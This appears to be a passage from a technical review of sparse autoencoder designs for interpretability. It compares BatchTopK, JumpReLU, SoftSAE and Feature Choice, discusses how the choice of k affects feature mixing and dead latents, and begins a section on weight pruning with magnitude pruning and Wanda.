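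The drawback is that an input's latents depend on the rest of its batch. If A shared a batch with an input that had four values above 3.0, A would get no latents. After training, Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace the batch rule with a fixed threshold θ, which is the smallest activation the rule kept in each batch, averaged over many batches. In the batch above, the smallest kept activation is 1.5. If it were 1.1 in a second batch, θ would be 1.3, and A and B would keep the same latents as before. If it were 2.5 instead, θ would be 2.0 and B would have no latents.

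BatchTopK fixes the average number of active latents exactly during training but only approximately afterwards. *SoftSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) reports that BatchTopK SAEs with k set to 320 averaged 302 active latents on Google's Gemma 2 2B, and those with k set to 100 averaged 108 on image embeddings.

Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs on a billion tokens, using activations from layer 8 of GPT-2 small and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. BatchTopK had a lower reconstruction error than top-k on both models and disturbed their next-token predictions less. On GPT-2 small, it also did better on both measures than JumpReLU SAEs, which learn their thresholds, at 16, 32 and 64 active latents. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK reconstructed the activations better than JumpReLU at all three settings, but JumpReLU disturbed the predictions less at 32 and 64.

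The number of active latents varied from one on some tokens to more than 80 on others, and was low on the opening marker. BatchTopK's gain over top-k seems to be real but small. In Stępień and colleagues' comparison on Gemma, it explained at least as much variance with 3–6% fewer active latents.

Bussmann and colleagues did not measure interpretability, but expected it to be similar to top-k's because the designs are so close. In *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs*, Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues (2025) suspect an "activation lottery", in which latents that fire rarely but strongly may displace weaker ones that carry more information. Their variant first scores each latent's activity over the whole batch, then selects only from the highest-scoring ones. On Pythia-160M, a small research model, some versions did better than BatchTopK on sparse probing and absorption, but BatchTopK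 had the best trade-off between automated interpretability score and reconstruction error.

The evidence for the lottery itself is weak. Those SAEs were trained on only 25 million tokens. On synthetic data designed to contain rare, strong features, BatchTopK explained about 99% of the variance, while the variant trained unstably and did much worse. Oozeer and colleagues had not yet checked which features either SAE recovered, which is the relevant test.

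### A learned threshold for each latent

A JumpReLU SAE gives latent i its own threshold θ_i. It keeps the pre-activation $a_i$ unchanged if it exceeds θ_i and sets it to zero otherwise. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, train it with a direct penalty on the active count:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_0$$

where $\|z\|_0$ is the number of non-zero latents. Although this count has no useful slope for any one input, the average loss over many inputs does change smoothly with the threshold, since a few inputs always have a pre-activation close to it. The method estimates the slope from those inputs alone. In a batch of N, it takes the set W of inputs whose pre-activation lies within a narrow window of width ε around θ_i and computes

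$$\frac{1}{N\varepsilon} \sum_{x \in W} \left( 2\theta_i\, d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x}) - \lambda \right)$$

The first term in the brackets estimates how much the error would rise if the latent were set to zero, and λ is the penalty that doing so would remove. Training lowers the threshold if the first term is larger on average and raises it if λ is larger.

If the latents' directions are at right angles, keeping an activation a reduces the squared error by a² and adds λ to the penalty, so the best threshold is √λ for every latent. With λ at 1, the activations 3.0, 2.2 and 2.1 are kept for input A, and 1.5 is kept for input B. BatchTopK selects the same activations, and the penalty doesn't shrink the values that are kept. In real SAEs the directions overlap, so each latent may need a different threshold, whereas BatchTopK uses a single threshold for all latents after training.

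JumpReLU in this form controls no count exactly, not even the average, so λ needs the same trial and error as with an L1 penalty. Bussmann and colleagues call this a major drawback and state that nobody can set the active count of a JumpReLU SAE explicitly. But Rajamanoharan and colleagues had already tried a penalty with a target:

$$\lambda \left( \frac{\|z\|_0}{L_{target}} - 1 \right)^2$$

On Gemma 2 9B, this brought the average close to the target with about the same trade-off between error and active count. But the penalty as written applies to each input separately, so it also discourages the count from varying between inputs.

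For their main comparison, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B activations from 8 billion tokens. At the same average number of active latents, inserting JumpReLU reconstructions into the model disturbed its predictions no more than inserting top-k reconstructions, and often slightly less. JumpReLU SAEs also had few dead latents without an auxiliary loss.

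Five people rated the interpretability of latents from JumpReLU, top-k and gated SAEs by judging whether each latent responded to one thing. They didn't know which method had produced each latent, and their ratings were similar across methods. With only 135 latents per method, the study could easily have missed a difference of less than about 12 percentage points. In a larger automated test, a language model described 1,000 latents from each SAE and then predicted their activations from the descriptions. Average scores differed little between methods. The model made its predictions on the same texts it had used to write the descriptions, so the test doesn't measure how well the descriptions apply to new text.

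More latents fired on over 10% of tokens in JumpReLU and top-k SAEs than in gated SAEs. These frequently active latents tended to be harder to interpret, and they made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary, or fewer than 80 latents. But Oozeer and colleagues consider a larger share of such latents an advantage of their variant, because earlier work had found that some track meaningful properties such as position in the text.

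### Predicting k for each input

In *AdaptiveK*, Yao, Zhang and Du (2025) keep the top-k rule but choose a different k for each input. They had GPT-4.1-mini rate the complexity of 250,000 passages from 0 to 10, trained a linear model to predict the rating from the activation vector of a passage's last token, and converted the prediction into a k between 20 and 320. Their SAEs reconstructed activations better than seven other types with similar numbers of active latents, and did well on several SAEBench measures.

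All the SAEs in the main comparison trained on only 250,000 activation vectors in batches of 2,048, or about 122 training steps. The results may therefore show which method learns fastest at the start, and be weak evidence of which is best when fully trained. It is also unclear why the complexity a reader perceives in a passage should match the number of latents needed for its last token.

SoftSAE, which Stępień and colleagues published in May 2026, learns k from the reconstruction error instead. A small network reads the activation vector x and predicts

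$$\hat{k} = k_{max} \cdot \sigma(\mathrm{MLP}(x))$$

where MLP is a network with one hidden layer and σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In the experiments, $k_{max}$ was twice the target average k.

A hard top-k selection would give this network no gradient. During most of training, SoftSAE therefore multiplies each latent's activation by a weight between 0 and 1, with larger weights for larger activations. The weights sum to k̂, so k̂ can be 2.7, and raising it slightly lets slightly more activation through. A further loss term limits the average of k̂ over inputs:

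$$\frac{1}{\beta} \ln\left(1 + e^{\beta(\mathbb{E}[\hat{k}] - k)}\right)$$

With β at 5, this is close to zero when the average is well below k and grows almost linearly once the average exceeds k. The network can use more latents for one input if it uses fewer for others.

With soft selection, latents with tiny weights can still carry information, so more than k̂ of them may contribute to the reconstruction. SoftSAE therefore freezes the small network, rounds k̂ and uses ordinary top-k selection for the last 10,000 of about 146,000 training steps on Gemma, as it does at inference. The predicted k̂ is then a strict upper limit on the number of active latents for each input, but the average across inputs is only close to the target.

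Stępień and colleagues tested the method on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and on image embeddings from CLIP, which represents images and text in a shared space. They also included Matryoshka SAEs, which use BatchTopK and train nested dictionaries of increasing size. The table gives their Gemma results for two of the five targets. Lower scores are better for absorption, and higher scores are better for SCR (with two latents ablated) and TPP (with ten latents ablated).

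| Target k | Method | Average active count | Variance explained | Absorption | SCR | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Top-k | 40.0 | 0.857 | 0.275 | 0.108 | 0.022 |
| 40 | BatchTopK | 38.3 | 0.857 | 0.267 | 0.109 | 0.023 |
| 40 | Matryoshka | 37.2 | 0.845 | 0.056 | 0.195 | 0.044 |
| 40 | SoftSAE | 36.7 | 0.846 | 0.226 | 0.139 | 0.023 |
| 320 | Top-k | 320.0 | 0.927 | 0.048 | 0.131 | 0.174 |
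| 320 | BatchTopK | 302.3 | 0.928 | 0.072 | 0.145 | 0.062 |
| 320 | Matryoshka | 297.3 | 0.914 | 0.110 | 0.210 | 0.178 |
| 320 | SoftSAE | 302.4 | 0.920 | 0.029 | 0.178 | 0.250 |

Predicting k with SoftSAE did not improve reconstruction at the same average count, although it should if a fixed k wastes latents on simple inputs. SoftSAE explained less variance than BatchTopK at all five targets on Gemma, even at 320, where their active counts were almost equal. On CLIP, it was roughly level with top-k.

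The case for SoftSAE therefore depends on the quality of its features. It had less absorption than top-k at four of the five targets, but Matryoshka SAEs, which don't predict k, had much less than SoftSAE at every target up to 160. The SCR and TPP results are harder to use as evidence because Chanin found both metrics unreliable. SoftSAE's large TPP lead at a target of 320 exceeds his estimate of the noise, but at a target of 80 SoftSAE scored below top-k.

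Stępień and colleagues did not collect human ratings or automated interpretability scores, but they did look at which images received the lowest and highest values of k̂. The lowest went mostly to images of single objects on plain backgrounds, often birds, and the highest to images with text or several objects. Covering parts of a complex image with black rectangles lowered k̂, but it fell further when the same content was blurred or filled in more naturally. The rectangles' sharp artificial edges apparently raise k̂, as content does.

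The extra network is large because its hidden layer is as wide as the dictionary. With 16,384 latents and Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, it has about 38 million weights, compared with 75 million in the encoder and decoder together. It also has to run on every input, even after training. Training took about 6 hours on Gemma, compared with 2.5 for the other methods, and about 2 hours on CLIP, compared with 1.5. Stępień and colleagues attribute most of the slowdown to the soft selection, which becomes a bottleneck in dictionaries of around 65,000 latents.

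### Limiting how often each latent fires

Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, treats choosing which latents fire as selecting cells in a table with a row for each input and a column for each latent. Top-k limits the number of cells selected in each row. Mutual Choice limits only the total, which makes it essentially the same as BatchTopK, developed at about the same time. Feature Choice limits the number in each column, so each latent fires on a set number of inputs in the batch, the ones where its pre-activation is highest.

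If each latent in the example has a quota of one input, latents 1, 2 and 3 fire on A, and latents 4 and 5, which did not fire under BatchTopK, fire on B. But B loses latent 2, its strongest, because latent 2 has a higher value on A, and latent 5 fires although its value is only 0.1. A larger batch makes such conflicts less severe, but each latent must still fill its quota even if fewer inputs contain its feature.

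The quota does keep latents from dying for lack of a gradient, since every latent with a place in the batch is active somewhere and can learn. Equal quotas work poorly, however, because some features are far more common than others. Ayonrinde found that firing frequencies in existing SAEs roughly follow a Zipf distribution, as word frequencies do, and set the quota of the latent with frequency rank i in proportion to

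$$\frac{1}{(i + \beta)^{\alpha}}$$

with α at 1 and β at about 6.8 for GPT-2 small. In a batch of 1,536 inputs, with 24,576 latents and 0.8% of them active on average, this gives the rarest latents one input each. Equal quotas would give every latent about 12, and they lowered loss recovered by more than 10%.

Training starts with Mutual Choice and two auxiliary losses. One is AuxK, and the other applies the same idea to latents that still fire, but much less often than the Zipf curve predicts. An optional second phase switches to Feature Choice and needs no auxiliary loss. On layer 6 of GPT-2 small, Mutual Choice and Feature Choice both recovered more of the language model's loss than top-k with the same average number of active latents.

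Ayonrinde reports no dead latents with Feature Choice, but in the comparison at about 6,000 latents, top-k had none either. The paper also reports 0% dead latents for dictionaries of 16 and 34 million, although the experiments it describes go up to only 24,576. Its comparison figures for the two larger sizes come from other teams' SAEs on different models. A quota keeps latents live by construction, so a death rate of zero is weak evidence that they represent anything.

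During training, Feature Choice fixes how many inputs each latent fires on. This also fixes the average number of active latents per input, but the number can still vary between inputs. The opening marker still used about ten latents. To analyse a single text, Ayonrinde suggests replacing the quotas with a threshold, as in JumpReLU. The firing rates then hold only approximately, and a rare latent is not guaranteed to fire. Ayonrinde reports results for reconstruction and dead latents, but no interpretability scores.

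## How the choice of k affects reconstruction and interpretability

Researchers have to choose k whether it applies to every input or only on average. A higher k lowers the reconstruction error, as in Gao and colleagues' formula for GPT-4. The effect on interpretability is less clear, because lowering k improves some measures and worsens others.

### The trade-off between error and monosemanticity

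In *Beyond the Hard Budget*, Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026) measured how k affects reconstruction and interpretability on three vision models, each of which turns an image into a vector. CLIP and SigLIP2 learned to match images with text, while the vision transformer (ViT) learned to classify images. The top-k SAEs all had 8,192 latents and used the auxiliary loss AuxK to counter dead latents. They trained on the models' vectors for images from either ImageNet (1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes) or the more varied Open Images (about 507,000). For each model and dataset, only k changed. Each cell of the table gives R² and then the mean monosemanticity score.

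| Model | Images | k = 32 | k = 64 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | ImageNet | 0.775 / 0.498 | 0.824 / 0.464 | 0.873 / 0.424 |
| CLIP | Open Images | 0.700 / 0.416 | 0.758 / 0.386 | 0.810 / 0.360 |
| SigLIP2 | ImageNet | 0.774 / 0.586 | 0.827 / 0.576 | 0.871 / 0.560 |
| SigLIP2 | Open Images | 0.685 / 0.536 | 0.752 / 0.519 | 0.803 / 0.500 |
| ViT | ImageNet | 0.776 / 0.346 | 0.808 / 0.239 | 0.839 / 0.155 |
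| ViT | Open Images | 0.659 / 0.189 | 0.704 / 0.129 | 0.742 / 0.091 |

Reconstruction improves and monosemanticity falls in every row. The fall is about 4% for SigLIP2 on ImageNet and more than half for the ViT. Each number is an average over three runs with a standard deviation of at most 0.003, so even the small declines are probably real.

The score for latent j compares every pair of images that activate it:

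$$\mathrm{MS}_j = \frac{\sum_{a<b} u_a u_b\, s_{ab}}{\sum_{a<b} u_a u_b}$$

Here $s_{ab}$ is the cosine similarity of images a and b, and $u_a$ is the latent's activation on image a, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The similarities come from the vision model whose vectors the SAE decomposes. Unrelated images may have higher similarities in one model than in another, so the scores are comparable within a row of the table but not between models.

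Part of the decline occurs because latents are active on more images as k increases. The average latent is active on a fraction k/m of the images, which rises from 0.4% at k = 32 to 1.6% at k = 128.

Jacquier and colleagues also report class purity, the share of a latent's activating images that belong to its most common class. Raising k lowers the maximum purity an average latent can reach. The ImageNet validation set has 50,000 images, 50 per class, and an average latent fires on 195 of them at k = 32 and 781 at k = 128. Even if it fires on every image of one class, its purity cannot exceed 50/195, or 26%, at k = 32 and 50/781, or 6.4%, at k = 128. The measured averages for the ViT were 24.4% and 6.5%. The second average can exceed the limit because latents that fire on fewer images have higher limits. A fall in purity at higher k is therefore weak evidence that the latents have become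 worse. A latent for stripes would also have low purity at any k, because many classes of object have stripes.

### Penalties that act before the selection

Latents outside the top k receive no gradient, so nothing in a top-k SAE discourages a latent from narrowly missing the cutoff. In the five-latent example (3.0, 2.2, 2.1, 0.4 and −1.0, with k at 2), the third latent could be among the top two on a slightly different input. Jacquier and colleagues suspected that penalizing activations before the selection would make latents more selective, and tested two such penalties separately.

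Write $a_i^+$ for the pre-activation of latent i with negative values set to zero, S for the k selected latents, and A for all latents that the top-k rule selects at least once in the training batch. For one input, the penalties are

$$R_{off} = \sum_{i \in A,\; i \notin S} a_i^+ \qquad\qquad R_{ratio} = \frac{\sum_{i \in A} a_i^+}{\sqrt{\sum_{i \in A} (a_i^+)^2}}$$

The off-support penalty $R_{off}$ is the sum of the unselected activations. In the example, if all five latents are in A, it equals 2.1 + 0.4 = 2.5, and training pushes both activations towards zero. The ratio penalty $R_{ratio}$ includes the selected latents too. It is 7.7/4.29, or about 1.79, and would fall to 1.50 if the third latent went to zero. Doubling all the activations leaves it unchanged, so training can't reduce it by shrinking them all equally, as it can with an ordinary L1 penalty. Its square is roughly the number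 of latents that matter, here 3.2.

In trained SAEs, the off-support penalty hardly changes the selected activations but suppresses the rest. The ratio penalty raises the largest activation and makes the others fall off faster. The table shows mean monosemanticity at k = 64.

| Model | Images | No penalty | Off-support penalty | Ratio penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | ImageNet | 0.464 | 0.505 | 0.483 |
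| CLIP | Open Images | 0.386 | 0.424 | 0.401 |
| SigLIP2 | ImageNet | 0.576 | 0.591 | 0.575 |
| SigLIP2 | Open Images | 0.519 | 0.545 | 0.522 |
| ViT | ImageNet | 0.239 | 0.309 | 0.289 |
| ViT | Open Images | 0.129 | 0.217 | 0.195 |

Across the three values of k, the off-support penalty raised monosemanticity in all 18 comparisons and kept R² within 0.005 of the unpenalised SAE's. The ratio penalty raised monosemanticity in 16 of the 18 and improved R² in all of them, by up to 0.024.

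For each comparison, the team chose the penalty strength that gave the highest monosemanticity on validation images without worsening reconstruction. They measured the scores above on separate test images, so the gains are unlikely to be an artefact of that choice. Class purity, which they did not use to choose the strength, also rose. At k = 32, the off-support penalty raised it from 22% to 28% for CLIP and from 24% to 38% for the ViT. But a latent that fires at the average rate can reach a purity of at most 26%, so the penalty must also have changed how often latents fire, which may account for some of the gain.

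The penalties weaken the case for a small k. In five of the six rows, an SAE with k = 64 and the off-support penalty had better reconstruction and higher monosemanticity than an unpenalised SAE with k = 32. The exception was the ViT on ImageNet, where the smaller k gave higher monosemanticity.

Both penalties also make the exact value of k less important after training. With either one, reconstruction error stayed almost flat when more latents were kept than the SAE was trained with, whereas it rises in an ordinary top-k SAE. When fewer were kept, only the ratio penalty helped. With CLIP and k = 64, a classifier using the SAE's activations reached about 82% accuracy with or without a penalty, but it needed far fewer latents per image with the ratio penalty.

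The penalties had to be limited to latents in A, because nothing counteracts a penalty on latents that the top-k rule never selects. When Jacquier and colleagues removed the limit, the number of dead latents rose in nearly every setting. The worst case was CLIP on Open Images at k = 32, where the number rose from 40 to 2,514, or 31% of the dictionary. They ran this test with one seed, but the difference is far too large to be chance. When they applied an L1 penalty to the selected latents as well as the unselected ones in A, reconstruction deteriorated much faster as the penalty grew, and monosemanticity peaked at a lower value.

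A possible drawback of the off-support penalty is that it lowers the activation of every latent that narrowly misses selection, including latents whose feature is present in the image. Monosemanticity and purity cannot detect this because both are computed only from images on which a latent fires.

### Why a small k mixes features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that too small a k makes the latents themselves wrong. Choosing k for monosemanticity alone would mean using the smallest k with tolerable reconstruction, which could therefore be too small.

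Their simplest case has two features at right angles, each with strength 1 when present, and an SAE with two latents and k = 1. If each latent points along a different feature, the SAE misses one feature completely when both are present, because it can use only one latent. Now suppose latent 1 tilts towards feature 2, so that its direction mixes features 1 and 2 in a ratio of 60 to 40.

| Features present | Share of inputs | Squared error, separate latents | Squared error, tilted latent 1 |
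|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 only | 40% | 0 | 0.308 |
| Both | 40% | 1 | 0.077 |
| Neither | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.4 | 0.154 |

The tilted latent does worse when only feature 1 is present but much better when both features are present, and the average error falls by more than half. Training therefore favours a latent that matches neither feature.

In this example, the SAE can even reach zero error if latent 1 points along feature 1, and latent 2 points halfway between the two features and fires when both are present. But then no latent represents feature 2, and the latent for feature 1 stays off on half of the inputs that contain feature 1, which resembles feature absorption.

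Chanin and Garriga-Alonso extend the argument to any number of orthogonal features. They start from an SAE whose latents match the features exactly. On inputs where latent i is active and feature j is present but misses the top k, tilting latent i towards feature j by a small amount ε reduces the squared error by about $2\varepsilon m_i m_j$, where $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the strengths of the two features. On inputs where feature j is absent or has its own active latent, the error rises only in proportion to ε². When ε is small enough, the reduction is larger than the increase, so gradient descent moves away from the correct solution even if it starts there.

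The argument applies whenever some inputs have more than k features. An ordinary top-k SAE with k set to the average number of features per input would therefore still mix features, because some inputs have more than the average. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ran their experiments with BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs, which let the number of active latents vary between inputs. They expect ordinary top-k SAEs to behave like BatchTopK SAEs but did not test this.

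One experiment used synthetic data with five features, of which two were present on average. Feature 0 tended to occur with each of the other four, which were otherwise unrelated. A BatchTopK SAE with an average of 2 active latents learned all five features correctly. Another SAE was started from this correct solution and trained with an average of 1.8 active latents. Its latents for the other four features each picked up some of feature 0. When feature 0 instead tended to be absent whenever another feature was present, each of the four latents picked up a negative amount of it. With no correlation, the latents did not mix features.

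The proof does not fully explain this pattern. It leaves out the bias vectors that the experimental SAEs had, so it predicts a positive mixture for any two features that compete for a place, whatever their correlation. A likely explanation is that the decoder bias already supplies the average amount of a missing feature, so a latent improves reconstruction only by correcting for whether that feature is more or less common than usual when the latent fires.

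Negative mixtures could be a widespread problem in language models, since most topics rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a French poetry latent that contains a negative amount of the Harry Potter feature. Amplifying such a latent to steer a model also pushes the model in a direction that may not correspond to anything it represents.

A larger experiment used 50 features, with 11 present on average. With 5 active latents, every latent was a mixture of features. With 18, some latents were mixtures, but many were correct. At 5 active latents, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true features had 4.88. Researchers usually rank SAEs by their error at the same active count, which here would have led them to reject the correct dictionary. The comparisons of activation functions in the previous sections have the same weakness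 wherever the active count is too low, because a method could achieve lower error by mixing features more effectively.

Gradually changing k during training worked only when k decreased. SAEs that started at k = 20 and came down to 11 learned the correct features, while those that started at 2 and went up to 11 kept many of the mixtures of features they had learned early on. This supports Makhzani and Frey's practice of starting with a high k and lowering it, though they did so to prevent dead latents.

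### How to look for a suitable k

Nobody knows how many features are present in a real activation vector, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect sign. If many latents contain some of the same feature, their decoder columns point in more similar directions. Their measure is the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of columns:

$$c_{dec} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)} \sum_{i<j} |\cos(d_i, d_j)|$$

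Suppose two latents represent orthogonal features, but each also contains a 0.3 component of the same third feature. Their cosine similarity is then 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 instead of 0. In the 50-feature experiment, $c_{dec}$ was lowest at 11 active latents, the true number, and was still lowest near 11 when the features overlapped slightly.

The right k also depends on dictionary size. With 25 latents for the 50 features, $c_{dec}$ was lowest when k was near 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most common features were present on average. A k that suits one dictionary may therefore be too small for a larger one.

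For language models, they trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on 500 million tokens, using layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B. On both, $c_{dec}$ rose sharply once the active count fell below about 200. Performance on more than 100 sparse probing tasks peaked at about the same count. Chanin's later audit found a version of this probing test to be the most reliable of the general quality measures, which makes the agreement between probing and $c_{dec}$ more convincing. Most public SAEs whose active count they could check had fewer than 100 active latents.

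The value of 200 is approximate, because on Gemma's layer 5, $c_{dec}$ was nearly flat over a wide range above 200 and reached its minimum somewhere in that range. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using $c_{dec}$ mainly to rule out values of k that are clearly too low, together with other tests where available. Finding k this way also requires training a series of SAEs. They tried adjusting k automatically during training, which worked well on artificial data but needed a lot of tuning on language models.

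There may be no single right value of k. On layer 12 of Gemma, some latents appeared cleaner with an average of 750 active latents than with 200, while others appeared more mixed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that 750 was too many for some latents and too few for others, since each latent may need its own threshold. JumpReLU SAEs, which have a separate threshold for each latent, did much better than BatchTopK SAEs on sparse probing when many latents were active.

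SAEs with low active counts also do slightly worse on a test of how often latents fail to activate on relevant inputs. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model 15 texts that activate a latent, had it write ten similar ones, and measured the share of new texts that also activated the latent. They applied this test to Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 2. At a fixed dictionary size, the average share rose with the active count, even after they controlled for how often latents fire.

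The increase was small. With about 65,000 latents, average sensitivity ranged from 0.92 to 0.94 over active counts between roughly 20 and 200. Dictionary size mattered more, since SAEs with a million latents scored only 0.85 to 0.87. Tian and colleagues excluded latents that fired too rarely or did not respond to shortened texts, which removed 79% of the latents in the million-latent SAEs. But the failures they found seem genuine. In a blind test, human raters judged 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of those that had activated it.

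Monosemanticity falls when a latent fires on unrelated inputs, and sensitivity falls when it misses inputs it should fire on. A lower k removes weak activations, both stray and correct, so it can improve monosemanticity while worsening sensitivity. Monosemanticity may also fail to reveal a mixture of correlated features. For example, a latent that combines dogs and grass could still score well because the images it fires on all look much alike.

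The vision results therefore do not contradict Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. The suitable k for a vector that represents a whole image could also be 32 or lower. Jacquier and colleagues did not test any k below 32 or report $c_{dec}$, so this is still unknown.

Even the best k may not recover the true features. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, analyse SAEs without biases and prove full recovery only when the features are extremely sparse. In one of their examples, the model being studied represents two features in opposite directions. When both are present, with strengths 1.0 and 0.8, they mostly cancel, and the SAE's activations for them are 0.2 and 0. Changing k can't recover the original strengths because the activation vector contains only their difference.

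### Whether a small k inevitably kills latents

A small k can also leave many latents unused. Roy, Misra and Singh (2026) conclude in *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification* that this loss is intrinsic to sparsification, whatever the method, but their experiments limit activations and remove no weights from the SAE or the studied model.

Roy and colleagues studied a variational autoencoder (VAE) that compresses an image into ten numbers and rebuilds the image from them. They used two sets of artificial images: dSprites, simple black-and-white shapes that vary in five ways, and Shapes3D, coloured scenes that vary in six. They attached an SAE with 8,192 latents to a layer of 4,096 values inside the VAE, and a second SAE with 20 latents to the ten numbers.

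Training had three stages. The VAE trained alone for 30 epochs (passes through the data), and the SAEs then trained for ten epochs with k = 500 while the VAE stayed fixed. Finally, everything trained together for 50 epochs. In this last stage, k stayed at 500 for five epochs, fell to 50 over the next 40, and stayed there for the last five. The decline followed

$$k = 50 + 450\cos(\pi\tau/2)$$

where τ goes from 0 to 1 over the 40 epochs. Halfway through, k was still about 368, so most of the reduction came late.

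In a separate set of runs, an L1 penalty replaced the top-k rule in the last stage, and its weight rose from 0.001 to 0.1. Roy and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it fired on less than 0.1% of the evaluation images, and as specialised if its mutual information with one of the varying factors exceeded 0.5. They report these results at the end of training:

| Images | Method | Dead latents | Specialised latents | Image error |
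|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Top-k, k = 50 | 34.4% | 1,188 | 0.017 |
| dSprites | L1 penalty | 41.7% | 479 | 0.017 |
| Shapes3D | Top-k, k = 50 | 62.7% | 328 | 0.039 |
| Shapes3D | L1 penalty | 90.6% | 86 | 0.040 |

At k = 500, only 1.2% of latents were dead on dSprites and 4.8% on Shapes3D. Training for another 100 epochs at k = 50 revived almost none of the dead latents, whose share went from 34.4% to 34.7% on dSprites and from 62.7% to 59.8% on Shapes3D. The image error was stable throughout, as was a measure of how cleanly the VAE's ten numbers separate the varying factors.

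Several of the other numbers are unreliable. The table above gives 1,188 specialised latents for dSprites at k = 50, but elsewhere the paper gives 1,188 as the count at k = 500 and says it fell to 328. The extended training results suggest that 1,188 is the count at k = 50. Roy and colleagues report that the dSprites count fell by 54% during those 100 epochs. A 54% fall from 1,188 would leave about 546, close to the 555 listed in another of their tables, apparently from the end of the extended training. The same fall from 328 would leave about 151. If 1,188 is the count at k = 50, the paper gives no valid dSprites count at a higher k, and so no evidence that the count declined as k fell. For Shapes3D, it reports a drop from 905 to 328.

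The number of specialised latents also depends heavily on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.3, dSprites has 2,124 and Shapes3D has 1,165. At 0.5 the order reverses, with 555 for dSprites and 592 for Shapes3D. This undermines the claim that more complex images always lead to a worse collapse.

Mutual information is also a poor way to compare values of k. At k = 50, an average latent fires on 0.6% of images, so whether it fired gives at most about 0.05 bits of information about anything. Roy and colleagues do not mention correcting for this. Without a correction, the count would tend to fall as k decreases, even if every latent still responded to exactly one thing.

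The paper describes the top-k SAEs as 90% sparse, but with 50 of 8,192 latents active, 99.4% are inactive. The 90% is the reduction from 500 active latents to 50. Roy and colleagues attribute the larger number of dead latents under the L1 penalty to its higher sparsity of 99.5–99.6%, but that corresponds to 33 to 41 active latents, not far below 50. The difference in sparsity can hardly explain why 90.6% of latents were dead on Shapes3D under L1, compared with 62.7% under top-k. In the one L1 run on Shapes3D that they plot, about 90% were dead from the beginning of the last stage, when the penalty was at its weakest.

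The image error may be stable because it doesn't depend on the SAE. Roy and colleagues compare the original image with the rebuilt one, but the VAE can rebuild an image from its ten numbers without the SAE. They do not specify whether the SAE's reconstruction replaces the VAE's own activations. If it does not, the image error could stay the same even if the SAE failed completely. The measure of how well the ten numbers separate the factors has the same problem. The "paradox" they describe, in which the overall representation stays intact while latents die, may only mean that the VAE works without the SAE.

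The death rates are more reliable. They varied little between the three runs, and halving the threshold for a dead latent changed them by about one percentage point. But they do not show that the loss is unavoidable. Top-k and L1 each have a known way of killing latents. Top-k gives unselected latents no gradient, and an L1 penalty can push a latent down until it never fires. Finding dead latents under both methods, without an effective remedy, therefore doesn't show that sparsity itself is the cause. Another 100 epochs of the same training were unlikely to revive latents that received no gradient.

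Roy and colleagues apparently didn't use AuxK, but they used two other remedies for dead latents. One adjusted each latent's bias according to how often it fired. The other reinitialized latents that had been inactive for more than five epochs, but only when over half of the dictionary was dead. On dSprites, the dead share ended at 34.4%, so reinitialization may never have been triggered there.

SAEs trained with AuxK have far fewer dead latents. With the same dictionary size and an even lower k of 32, Jacquier and colleagues found at most 196 dead latents (2.4%) when they used neither of their penalties. The comparison is not exact, because they used different data and counted only latents that never fired on the test images. The text-embedding SAEs described earlier allow a closer comparison because only the auxiliary loss changed. Adding it at k = 64 left almost no latents dead.

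A lower k makes latents more likely to die, and Roy and colleagues' results fit that pattern. But they did not include a run that kept k at 500 throughout the last stage, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of lowering k from the effect of training for 50 more epochs on activations that kept changing as the VAE trained. Testing whether the loss of latents is intrinsic to a lower k would require that run and another at k = 50 with AuxK.

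## How weight pruning works and how it disturbs a model's activations

Latents can also behave differently when someone prunes the studied model's weights, because the SAE then receives different activations.

Nearly all the weights of a large language model are in its linear layers. A linear layer multiplies an input vector u by a matrix W, where $W_{ij}$ is the weight from input j to output i. Unstructured pruning sets a fixed share of these weights to zero, often half. The three common methods differ in how they choose which weights to remove and in whether they adjust the remaining ones.

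### Magnitude pruning and Wanda

Magnitude pruning, which needs no data, scores each weight by $|W_{ij}|$ and removes the lowest-scoring weights, usually within a layer or across the whole network.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, introduced Wanda, which also takes the size of the inputs into account:

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \|X_j\|_2$$

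Here $X_j$ is the vector of input j's values on every token of a small text sample. Sun and colleagues used 128 passages. The vector's length is proportional to the input's root-mean-square (RMS) size, so using the RMS size instead would rank the weights in the same order. Wanda compares only weights that lead to the same output, so every output loses the same share of its weights. In language models, this worked better than comparing weights across a whole layer, for magnitude pruning as well as for Wanda. Sun and colleagues did not see the same advantage in image classifiers.

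Suppose an output has two weights, 0.9 and 0.5, and pruning must remove one. Their inputs average zero, are uncorrelated, and have RMS values of 0.1 and 2.0, respectively.

| Method | Scores | Weight removed | Mean squared output error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5² × 2.0² = 1.0 |
| Wanda | 0.09 and 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9² × 0.1² = 0.0081 |

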